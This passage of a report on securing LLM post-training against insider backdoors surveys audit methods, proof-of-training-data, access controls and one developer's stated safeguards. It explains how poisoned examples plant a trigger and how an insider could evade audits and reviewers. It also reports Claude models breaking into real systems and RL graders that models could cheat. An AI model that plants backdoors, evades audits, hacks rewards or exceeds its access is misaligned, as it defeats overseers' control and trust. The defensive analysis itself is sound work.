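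Labelling contractors, and many data engineers, can change examples but not weights or random numbers. Kaneko proved that such attackers cannot plant a backdoor if the rule that distinguishes its triggers from other inputs is too hard to learn from examples. The attacker has to teach the model that rule through labelled examples, and anyone with an equally large set of correctly labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. The result also covers reversed preference labels.

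Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Models trained by the defender, who did not know the position, reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

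The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggers. If the garden centre had 50 messages that it knew would activate the backdoor, it could learn the lighthouse rule, but it would already know that the backdoor existed. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an incident, when a developer wants to know what else activates the backdoor. In one test, an existing search method found enough triggers without being given the rule, as long as the rule required no more than about eight phrases to appear together, but the method had to be given the payload.

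### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of the two answers. The *u* cancels out, so the result should be *x* + *y*.

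All three questions are random, so even if somebody had corrupted the answer to *x* + *y*, the user would almost certainly never ask that question. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. After 101 attempts with different values of *u*, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of simple yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The methods only query the model, so they would work on the undetectable backdoors of 2022 if the task had the right structure. The same researchers also proved that no such method can work without some assumption about the task. Nobody knows, for example, how to split a question about pruning roses into random questions whose answers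 combine into good advice.

The 2022 paper proposed another defence, which adds random noise to an input and averages the model's answers. This removes backdoors that rely on very small changes to the input, but the defender needs to know roughly how large those changes are, and a trigger phrase in a text can be any length.

### Proof-of-training-data

Instead of searching the model, an auditor can check that the declared data and code really produced it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this proof-of-training-data. It works in four steps:

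1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every example and combines these hashes with a chosen number to make the random seed. The seed determines the order of the data and any random starting weights. The developer can record hashes of the code and settings at the same time.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments.
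3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training with the declared data and code.
4. The auditor compares the resulting weights with the next saved checkpoint and accepts the segment if they are close enough.

Tying the seed to the data makes it much harder to invent a different dataset later that fits the same checkpoints, because changing one letter of one example changes the whole order of the examples. As with any seed, someone other than the insider should choose the number, because an insider who chose its 32 bits could try up to 4.3 billion orders.

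The auditor can also check every segment cheaply. A model usually predicts an example slightly better just after training on it, so the auditor calculates

*M* = (average error on unseen examples) − (error on this example)

for a small sample and looks for a rise at the right checkpoint. When Choi and colleagues sampled 1% of the examples, these checks cost 1.3% as much as the original training. They reveal data that the developer claims to have used but left out. They cannot reveal extra data, because the auditor does not know which examples to test, so finding poison that somebody added secretly depends on re-running the right segment.

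### The chance of re-running the right segment

Suppose a run has *n* segments, an unreported change affects *k* of them, and the auditor re-runs *m* at random. The chance of picking at least one affected segment is

1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 100 segments, one of them affected and 10 re-runs, the chance is 10%. It rises to 42% if the change affects five segments and to 99.9% if it affects 50. An insider who wants to avoid the auditor would therefore put all the poison in one segment, which takes 95 re-runs to find with 95% probability.

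The auditor should choose which segments to re-run only after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints, so that an insider cannot plant a backdoor in a segment they know won't be checked. A backdoor planted late goes through less further training that might remove it, so the auditor could always re-run the last few segments and a random sample of the rest. Small post-training stages may need little enough compute to repeat in full, but repeating the Amazon team's main SFT stage would take another 13 days on 512 processors.

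### Why honest re-runs give different weights

Even if the auditor re-runs the right segment, the comparison may not reveal the change. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because it would round down each time. Adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 would give 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. These small differences build up during training, so two honest runs end with different weights.

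The auditor therefore has to allow for some difference. If the segment starts at weights *W*₀, the developer's checkpoint is *W*₁ and the re-run gives *W*₂, Choi and colleagues measure

‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖ / ½(‖*W*₂ − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖),

which is the gap between the two results as a share of how far the weights moved. If the tolerance were 10%, a secret change that shifted the result by 5% would pass.

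Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. Re-running a training segment revealed secret data that had increased its size by 5%. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million, whereas fifty poisoned examples of 500 tokens each would total only 25,000. The researchers say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash the model's answers before the model writes them.

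### Making training exactly repeatable

If a re-run always gave identical weights, the auditor would not need a tolerance, and even one extra example would almost certainly change the checkpoint's hash. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, achieved identical re-runs for the pre-training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Their software fixes the order of additions in every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data. Anyone can repeat a training step on a single NVIDIA, Apple or ordinary computer processor and compare the result bit for bit.

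No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check different steps. This only works if every step is checked, because the chance of picking the right step is the same as before. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor repeats the entire run and then uses a tree of hashes to find where the two runs first differ. If each comparison halves the possible range, an auditor could find the first wrong step among the 7,112 in the Amazon SFT stage in 13 comparisons.

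Fixing the order of calculations slows them down. *DASH* (2026) reports that the repeatable mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, so the same work can take about 1.6 times as long. Better scheduling made the backward pass, the slower half of that computation, up to 1.28 times faster. The paper also describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, where engineers use it to find out why runs fail. Developers may therefore already accept some of the slowdown for other reasons.

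Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because one program usually generates the model's answers and another trains on them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make the two programs' results match bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, made generation repeatable with about 34% overhead and helped extend the method to fully repeatable reinforcement learning. A developer still could not hash the model's answers before training, but it could hash the tasks, grader code and seed. An auditor could then regenerate the answers and check the rewards.

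### Proofs that keep the data private

An outside auditor who re-runs training needs the developer's data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical certificate that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, lets the auditor check the training without learning anything about the private inputs.

So far, such proofs suit small updates best. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims the first complete system for proving this kind of fine-tuning. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues prove that a model came from a public starting checkpoint, a declared training program and a dataset whose hash the developer had recorded. They consider this feasible today for real adapter training. Runs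 like the Amazon team's, which update a large model over many stages, are much harder to prove.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well a finished model predicts text that the auditor chooses, because they consider proving the full training process too computationally demanding for large language models. For the operations they covered, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times don't depend on the length of training, because the proof doesn't cover the training. A model with the turnip backdoor would pass if the auditor's text never mentioned a lighthouse.

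### Declared data can still be poisoned

Even a complete proof of training shows only that the declared data and code produced the model. If an employee's 50 lighthouse examples are in the declared dataset, every hash will match, every re-run will give the right weights, and the model will still recommend turnips. The checks will also pass if the grader has a hidden rule or the base checkpoint already had a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem shows that the random numbers must also come from a trustworthy source.

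With such a proof in place, an insider who trained on unrecorded data or edited the weights between stages would risk a mismatch. A signature on the final checkpoint could extend this protection to release. To avoid a mismatch, the insider would have to leave the poison in the declared data or code, where an audit might find it, although text filters have missed most poison that looks harmless. If training is exactly repeatable, investigators could also remove the suspected examples after an incident, repeat the training and see whether the backdoor disappears, without wondering whether rounding errors had made the difference.

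## Security analyses of access controls for a post-training run

Mathematical checks can confirm that a declared dataset produced a model, but a developer still has to control who can add to that dataset. Access controls determine who can change data, code and weights, and who must approve those changes first. Most of the advice about access controls comes from expert analysis and practices that software companies use. Hardly anyone has measured how well these controls work in an AI training pipeline.

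### Where the advice comes from

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. It used their views to define five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND offers the measures at each level as a starting point, not a complete standard.

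RAND says that SL2 does not cover insiders, and that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that covers them, and it groups disgruntled employees with criminal hackers. Defending against an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service would presumably require SL4 or SL5.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, drawing on the opinions of more than 20 leaders and experts. Rules for what AI agents may access came third in importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell security audits or tools for monitoring agents.

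*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, is more detailed. It adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Government agencies have used these controls for years, which is a good reason to take them seriously but little evidence of how well they would stop a data engineer from adding 50 poisoned examples to the training data.

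Banerjee and Aarne focus on tampering, and say that nobody has produced an equivalent of RAND's framework for it. To get better evidence, they propose that security firms attack a replica of a company's training pipeline, first with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then with less of both in each round. The point at which the defenders began to catch the attackers would show how much protection is enough.

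### Getting a file into the training data

Suppose Ana, on the garden centre's AI team, writes a file of 400 example questions and answers about pruning. Fifty of the questions mention a lighthouse, and their answers end by recommending turnips. Her colleague Ben reviews new data, and Carla launches training runs.

The first control is least privilege, which gives people only the access their jobs require. RAND includes it at SL1. Ana writes examples, so she can upload a file to a holding area but can't change the training set, the grader or the checkpoints. An intruder with her password would have the same limits.

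Least privilege also reduces the number of people the company has to trust. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. The chance that at least one person with write access to the training set is malicious is then about 18% if 200 people have access, and 0.8% if eight do.

The SL5 draft requires that data from outside the company stay in a holding area until automatic screening clears it, and that people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Ana wrote her file inside the company, so this rule might not apply to it. A developer worried about insiders should send staff files through the same process. Thiergart and colleagues warn that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

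Ana's file then needs two-person approval, which NIST calls dual authorization. The software has to enforce it, because people can get around a written policy, as someone did at xAI.

Ben's approval should apply to the hash of the exact file he reviewed. Otherwise Ana could show him 350 good answers and add the other 50 after he had accepted them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve changes to datasets and to the filters that screen them. The same rule can cover graders and training code, and common code-hosting tools already support it. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee suggests protecting system prompts with two of these tools' settings. One names the people who must approve changes to a particular file, and the other blocks direct edits to the main copy.

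Separation of duties goes further by having different people write a change, approve it and start the run that uses it. The person who launches a run usually chooses the data, the base checkpoint and the random seed. If Ana could launch the run, she could point it at an unapproved copy of her file. Carla should therefore be able to start a run only with files on the approved list, and should not be able to add files to it.

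Not every task needs three specialists. The Amazon contributor who wrote both logic puzzles and their graders could still do both jobs, as long as someone else approved the graders and neither of them could start the final run alone.

### Storing the data and recording changes

After Ben accepts the file, the system should put it in write-once storage, where people can read it but not alter or delete it. If Ana submits a new version, it needs a new approval. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in several places and recalculating the hashes regularly. Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice in May 2025. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, they want training data kept in signed databases that allow additions but no edits, with a traceable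 record of every modification.

Write-once storage preserves poisoned examples as well as clean ones. If Ben missed the lighthouse answers, they stay in the dataset permanently. This helps an investigator, because Ana cannot remove them.

A trustworthy copy of the data also makes another audit possible. In a separate post, Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. Ana's lighthouse questions contain the trigger, so the model would probably respond to them by recommending turnips. The auditor would then learn both the trigger and the payload without having to guess the trigger. The audit would take a lot of computing power, and the auditor might need some idea of which behaviour to look for. It could also miss inductive backdoors, whose triggers need not appear in the training data.

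The developer also needs a log that the people it describes cannot edit. One common method links each entry to the one before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* calculates a hash, the log stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

If Ana deletes the entry for her upload, the hashes after it no longer match. An administrator who controls the entire log could recalculate all of them, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest hash where that administrator can't change it, perhaps updating it every hour. RAND's SL4 adds hardware protection for monitoring logs.

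Deciding how much to record is harder. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights, gradients, settings and data at every training step, but expect this to take too much storage. The Amazon model has 106 billion parameters, which take up about 212 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving only the weights at all 7,112 steps of its main supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage would take about 1.5 petabytes. Saving checkpoints at intervals takes much less storage and is enough for the proof-of-training-data method.

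### Linking the checkpoint to its training run

Carla starts the run, and several days later it produces a new checkpoint. Somebody has to be able to show that the checkpoint came from the approved files. Software companies have a similar problem when they turn source code into a finished program, as the SolarWinds attack showed.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google proposed in 2021, has three main levels for the build process. Level 1 requires the developer to have a record of how the software was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent user-supplied instructions from accessing the signing key.

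For a training run, a level 1 record could be a text file in which Carla's script lists the datasets' hashes. Anyone who could edit the script could make it list false hashes. At level 2, the training platform would write and sign the list. At level 3, even a malicious training script should not be able to obtain the platform's signing key and sign a false list.

SLSA's build levels would not expose Ana's file. The record would correctly show that the run used it and that Ben had approved it. A newer part of SLSA covers source code, and its highest level requires a second person to review changes, but reviewing 400 pieces of gardening advice is a different task from reviewing code. Training runs are also often less orderly than software builds. When a team goes back to an earlier checkpoint, as the Amazon team did, the record would have to include that choice and who made it.

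The SL5 draft is stricter about code. It confines training and other work on the most sensitive weights to isolated systems called Weight Enclaves. These systems run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature, and nobody may write or edit code interactively inside them. If the developer classed graders and shared libraries as part of that code, an employee could not quietly patch them during a run.

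### Signing, releasing and serving the model

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed a file. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models. The tool lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list, so changing a single weight after signing makes the check fail.

Each stage of post-training should check a checkpoint's signature before loading it. This would stop an insider from swapping the checkpoint between SFT and reinforcement learning, unless the insider could also use the signing key. For sensitive operations on weights, the SL5 draft allows developers to split a secret between people so that no one can act alone. The same method could protect a signing key. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing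 standards do not adequately protect the integrity of checkpoints or control access to them.

A signature proves who approved a file but not that the model is safe. People outside the team that trained the model should therefore decide whether to release it to customers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to authorise each release and logging who approved it, what tests they ran and how they expected the model to behave.

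The decision to adopt a model matters because an insider may not need to break into anything. Banerjee guesses that the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model adopted would be to persuade colleagues to choose it, probably by giving it some impressive new ability. He recommends sign-off from several independent teams. Those teams also need time to test the model themselves, because a colleague's benchmark scores don't show whether it has a trigger.

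The final control compares the hash of the model on the servers with the hash of the approved one. Hashing a 212-gigabyte file takes about three and a half minutes at one gigabyte a second, so a developer could do this often. Developers frequently compress a model before serving it, which changes the hash. They would also have to sign the compressed version and keep the instructions for compressing it, so that someone else could repeat the process.

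An administrator who controls a server might load one file and report the hash of another. Banerjee and Aarne therefore prefer the check to use a hardware-enforced channel. The SL5 draft requires chips that can prove their identity and configuration using a key that the main computer cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues say commercial chips do not yet meet all their requirements.

### Advice written against theft

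Much of this advice assumes that the attacker wants to steal something. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, copying or imitation of the weights, and explicitly excludes the model's integrity. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the unauthorised disclosure of research methods and know-how.

A control that protects against theft can do almost nothing to prevent tampering. The SL5 draft, for example, puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, stealing the 212-gigabyte model would take 212 days. Ana's 50 examples might total 100 kilobytes, and the limit doesn't apply to them because they enter the systems rather than leave.

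RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) includes authorisation by several people for sensitive interactions with the weights, and a programme for detecting malicious insiders. To guard against backdoors, a developer could also apply these measures to anyone who can change training data, but RAND's report does not ask for this.

NIST adapted its general guidance on secure software development to generative AI in SP 800-218A (2024), which advises developers to check training and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it.

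| Guidance | Written mainly against | Most useful part for post-training |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights* | Theft of weights | Authorisation by several people and an insider programme at SL3; protected logs at SL4 |
| RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* | Disclosure of research methods | Limits on who learns how the pipeline works |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Theft and tampering | Two-person approval, signed code, screening of outside data |
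| NIST SP 800-53 | Theft and tampering in any computer system | Two-person approval |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Insecure AI development, including tampering | Checks on training data before use |
| SLSA | Tampering | Signed records of how a service produced a file |
| Model signing | Tampering | Detecting any change to the weights after signing |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Tampering | Controls on datasets, filters and releases |

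The SL5 draft has the broadest scope because it is meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and its list of protected assets includes inputs that an attacker could use to plant a backdoor. However, this version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, and leaves most everyday controls to other standards.

### Controls and audits for each route

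No single control covers every way of planting a backdoor. The table combines recommendations from these analyses with the audit methods and experiments in earlier sections. The last column is a judgement about what an insider could still do if the company applied each control properly.

| Route | Control that prevents it | Audit that would expose it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Two-person approval of the exact file; write-once storage | Scoring every example; comparing the data with its provenance record; running the data through the finished model | Harmless-looking examples that a reviewer accepts |
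| Preference labels | Contractors can write only their own labels; different people write the prompts | Second labels for a random sample; a search for patterns by contractor | Bias that resembles honest disagreement |
| Graders | Two-person approval of grader code, tasks and reward settings | Running the approved grader again on saved answers | Poisoned prompts with an honest grader; a harmful rule that looks like a bug fix |
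| Training code | Two-person approval; a platform that runs only signed code | Repeating part of the run with the approved code | Tampering in an outside library; changes too small to distinguish from rounding errors |
| Checkpoints | No write access for one person alone; signature checks before each stage and on the servers | Comparing hashes, then weights | Misuse of the signing key; a backdoor already in the file when someone signed it |
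| Safety classifiers | The same controls, with approvers from a different team | Reading the data closely; testing the finished classifier with changing attacks | A few dozen poisoned examples that pass review |

Safety classifiers should have different data approvers from the main model, because they are supposed to catch the main model's failures. If the same two people can approve data for both, anyone who compromises those two people could sabotage the model and its classifiers.

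### When the second person doesn't help

Two-person approval fails if the second person is also malicious. Suppose 20 people can approve data and one of them is working with Ana. If Ana chooses her own reviewer, she can always choose her accomplice. If the system chooses at random, each file has a 5% chance of going to her accomplice, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten files will. But about nine of those ten files would go to honest reviewers, who might notice the lighthouses.

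Requiring two approvals from randomly chosen people would defeat a single accomplice. Even if two of the 20 were accomplices, the system would have only a 1 in 190 chance of choosing both. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Random selection or rotation helps much less if only three people understand a particular grader, because there are so few approvers to choose from.

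A foreign intelligence service might place or recruit more than one person. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to stop such an adversary, and ask whether governments will have to help. An intruder who steals both Ana's and Ben's credentials has the same access as the two would have if they colluded. Physical security keys, which RAND introduces at SL2 for sensitive interactions, make such theft harder.

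A more common problem may be an honest reviewer who approves plausible data without reading it. If Ben reads a random 20 of Ana's 400 examples, he has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one that mentions a lighthouse. If Ana spreads the 50 lighthouse examples across ten files of 1,000 examples each, and Ben reads 20 from each file, the chance is about 63%. Even if he sees one, he has to realise that a sensible question about a garden near a lighthouse is suspicious.

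The system could help by choosing the sample itself, grouping similar examples from different files, and requiring Ben to explain what the data is for. Adding known bad examples to some files would show whether he was reading them. None of this would reliably expose poisoned data that looks harmless. For such data, approval mainly ensures that Ana's name is on the file and that she had to risk showing it to someone.

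### Emergencies and executives

NIST warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. A stalled training run may be expensive, but it is rarely such an emergency. A company could let one person take a model offline or restore an approved version, while still requiring two people to introduce new data, code or weights. In May 2025, when xAI restored its old system prompt, it mostly needed the power to undo a change, not to introduce a new one.

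Some emergency accounts will probably need broader access. They should expire quickly, and any use of them should immediately alert people outside the team. The platform could also block the release of any checkpoint made during emergency access until someone has reviewed the changes. Without such limits, an insider could cause a failure and use the emergency account to bypass approval.

An executive who can overrule the controls is a harder problem, because a rule can't protect against a chief executive who is exempt from it. Banerjee and Aarne compare the danger to the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron.

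The company can remove the exception from the software. For example, a release could require any three of five people to use their parts of a signing key, with some of the five outside the chief executive's line of command. The board or an outside auditor could keep a copy of the log. An executive could still order three people to sign, but could not make the release alone or without leaving a record.

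These measures can make it harder to disguise a secret loyalty as an ordinary decision. They should not prevent executives from openly deciding how a model behaves, which is part of their job. An executive can still dismiss the five people, appoint friends or redesign the system. Technical controls inside the company offer little protection against a determined leader with a compliant board.

### Contractors and AI agents

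Labelling contractors already have very little access, so least privilege works well for them. Banerjee thinks it unlikely that someone would plant a secret loyalty through human labels, partly because labellers are anonymous and trying to corrupt them would probably leave a paper trail. But he was considering sophisticated loyalties, and a simple backdoor might need fewer corrupted labels.

Giving a random sample of comparisons to a second contractor would reveal some reversed labels. If one contractor had reversed 200 labels and the company rechecked 5% of all comparisons, the sample would include about ten of the reversed ones. Ten disagreements might look normal, because honest people often disagree about which answer is better, but they would look more suspicious if all ten involved the same unusual subject, such as a lighthouse. The company can also stop contractors from labelling answers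 to prompts they wrote themselves. Rando and Tramèr's attack relied partly on contractors being able to do both.

The labelling company may be a bigger risk than any one labeller, because its staff could change the whole dataset before delivery. The developer could ask the company to sign each labeller's work as it arrives, but would still have to trust the signing system.

AI agents can undermine two-person approval without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose Ana's agent writes 400 training examples using her account, and Ben's agent reviews and accepts them using his. The log shows that one person wrote the examples and another approved them, but neither has read them. Each agent should therefore have its own identity and a narrow set of permissions, and its approval should not count as a person's.

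Two copies of the same model are not independent reviewers. If the model has a backdoor, the copy that reviews the training data may have it too, and might accept poisoned examples meant for its successor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government users have models from different developers check each other's work. AI companies could check training data in a similar way, although it would be safest to treat the result as advice to a human reviewer.

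The number of agents also makes human review difficult. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents proposed one change a day and a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working full time. The SL5 draft avoids some of this work by letting AI-written experiments run without full human review in confined environments, separate from the most sensitive weights. A person would then need to review only what went into a model intended for wider use.

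Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to it. They expect many defences against states to help against it too. An agent could be harder to contain than an employee in one respect, because it can work much faster than people can read its logs. Banerjee expects that an AI able to plant loyalties in its successors could also forge the history of code changes, which is another reason to keep that history where agents cannot write to it.

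### Objections about speed, cost and secrecy

The most serious practical objection is that these controls slow down research. Banerjee and Aarne agree that many of them would reduce productivity, and say that this keeps companies from adopting them. Researchers may try hundreds of data mixtures before choosing one, and waiting for approval each time could delay them by far more than the few minutes a reviewer spends on a file.

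A developer can leave early experiments fairly open and apply the full controls when data, code or weights move into a run intended for release. But it then has to review everything that enters that run, including datasets that researchers have used for months and assume to be safe. It also has to protect internal models that can change other training runs, even if customers never use them.

Some companies may prefer to wait until their models are more dangerous before adopting strict access controls. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to adopt its highest level of security within six months of deciding to, which would make waiting less risky. Waiting may work for theft, because a company can still lock up weights that nobody has stolen, but it works less well for backdoors. A new control cannot show who changed a dataset last year if nobody kept a record, and a backdoor in an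 old checkpoint can carry over into models built on it.

The controls vary greatly in cost. If each of the Amazon team's 9.01 million demonstrations took up 10 kilobytes, the set would take up about 90 gigabytes, and several write-once copies would be cheap. Hashes and signatures need very little computing power. Secure facilities, specialised chips and complete records of every training step are much more expensive. A developer could therefore start with the cheap controls on data and checkpoints without committing to the whole SL5 draft. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that stopping a large run to investigate an alarm wastes computing time, so a company should decide in advance who may stop one.

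Staff may object to being watched. NIST says conflicts with colleagues and signs of resentment can precede insider crimes, but warns that searching personnel records for these signs raises privacy concerns, and advises involving lawyers. Controls on files and releases are less intrusive because they apply to everyone and require no judgement about who seems disloyal. A company that relied more on these controls would miss some of the warnings that personnel records provide.

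Banerjee and Aarne recommend compartmentalisation, in which separate teams work on different data filters so that no insider can learn how to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this would concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system, one of whom could be the insider, and that it could make the filters worse.

Compartmentalisation can also reduce the number of colleagues who might notice tampering, as users did at xAI. Banerjee wants at least a company's alignment team and the people who test for dangerous behaviour to be able to read the system prompt and its history. A developer can likewise let many people read training data and graders but very few change them. Weights and filter designs need tighter limits on reading because a thief or an attacker could use them, so the company would have to choose a smaller group of inspectors from outside the team that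 maintains them.

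## What developers and laws say is in place

Frontier AI companies publish some of their security measures, and new laws require the largest developers to publish more. These documents describe what a company intends to do or says it has done, which is weaker evidence than a test of its controls. Most focus on stolen weights or misbehaving AI systems and only briefly cover human insiders who tamper with training.

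### What Anthropic has stated and promised

In its 2023 post *Frontier model security*, Anthropic argued that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and thought that even young companies could follow it.

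Anthropic later described its own controls more narrowly. Its 2025 report on ASL-3, a set of protections for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, listed two-party authorisation and a process for managing changes. The report presented both as ways to protect model weights from non-state attackers, but an employee can add poisoned examples to a dataset without accessing the weights.

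Anthropic made more recent statements in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals last updated on 19 October 2026. The table sorts the company's statements by type of control.

| Control | Stated as done | Promised with a date | Not mentioned in the October 2026 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change data, code and weights | Two-party authorisation and change management, to protect weights (2025); reviews of code changes (August 2026) | Major hardening against attempts to compromise weights or training, by 1 July 2027 | Whether one person alone can change training data or a grader |
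| Central logging | Signatures on the text that models send through internal systems (October 2026) | Central records of all critical AI development, by 1 January 2027 | How long the company will keep the records, and who could alter them |
| Insider risk | Automatic monitoring of AI agents (August 2026) | AI analysis of the central records for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, by 1 January 2027 | Staff vetting |
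| Audits for planted behaviour | Alignment assessments and some tests on model organisms (October 2026) | No firm date | How often the audits detect a planted backdoor |

The goal of keeping central records, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", matters most for backdoors. One of the company's stated reasons for it is to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated training. Both security goals had the same dates in October as in Anthropic's May 2026 roadmap. For the hardening goal, the company aims to complete only "a strong majority" of a list of improvements.

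The last column of the table does not show that these controls are missing. Anthropic removes details from the public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the full version to all full-time employees. This secrecy makes sense against outsiders but does little against a malicious full-time employee. It also prevents outsiders from judging how well the company guards against such an insider.

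By October, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. If it checked outputs against the approved weights, it could expose an insider who swapped or edited those weights after approval, but it would not detect a backdoor already in them. While building the prototype, the company also began signing the text that its models send through internal systems, and the signatures revealed one very rare and harmless fault.

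### Searching old records

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems after a configuration mistake gave them internet access. It found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while preparing material for outside reviewers.

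The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning. It first scanned them for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incident as serious as the four.

This shows that Anthropic keeps a great deal of evidence and can search it when it knows what to look for. But the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had looked at the right records. Tampering would be harder to find, because a program can easily recognise internet addresses, whereas an insider's change to a reward setting may look like any other change.

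### Reviews of training data and graders

Anthropic also used to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the check found nothing that existing reviews were missing, so the company stopped running it routinely. A more recent run on another sample also found nothing.

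That result is only weak evidence against poisoning. The check was for flagrant conflicts with the constitution that Claude could detect, and a sensible answer about roses that mentioned a lighthouse would not be one. The sample may also have been too small to find rare examples. Suppose a reviewer who recognises every poisoned example reads 10,000 randomly chosen examples and finds none poisoned. At 95% confidence, the true share could still be about 0.03%, or 150 examples in a dataset of 500,000. Some simple backdoors required fewer than that in experiments.

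Dropping the check may still have been reasonable, since a review that repeats other reviews takes time and adds little. But a developer can't tell how much poisoned data a review would miss without planting some as a test. Anthropic says it tested its alignment arguments on model organisms less extensively than planned.

Anthropic reviewed its reinforcement learning tasks and found that more than 10% had a problem, such as being broken, having a wrong setting or using a grader that the model could cheat. It disclosed the results on 31 August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the company froze changes to its production tasks for about a month in April while it examined them.

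These faults show that flawed graders entered production despite whatever checks existed at the time, though nobody has suggested that the faults were deliberate. A flawed grader planted by an insider would have been one of many, and the insider could have called it a mistake.

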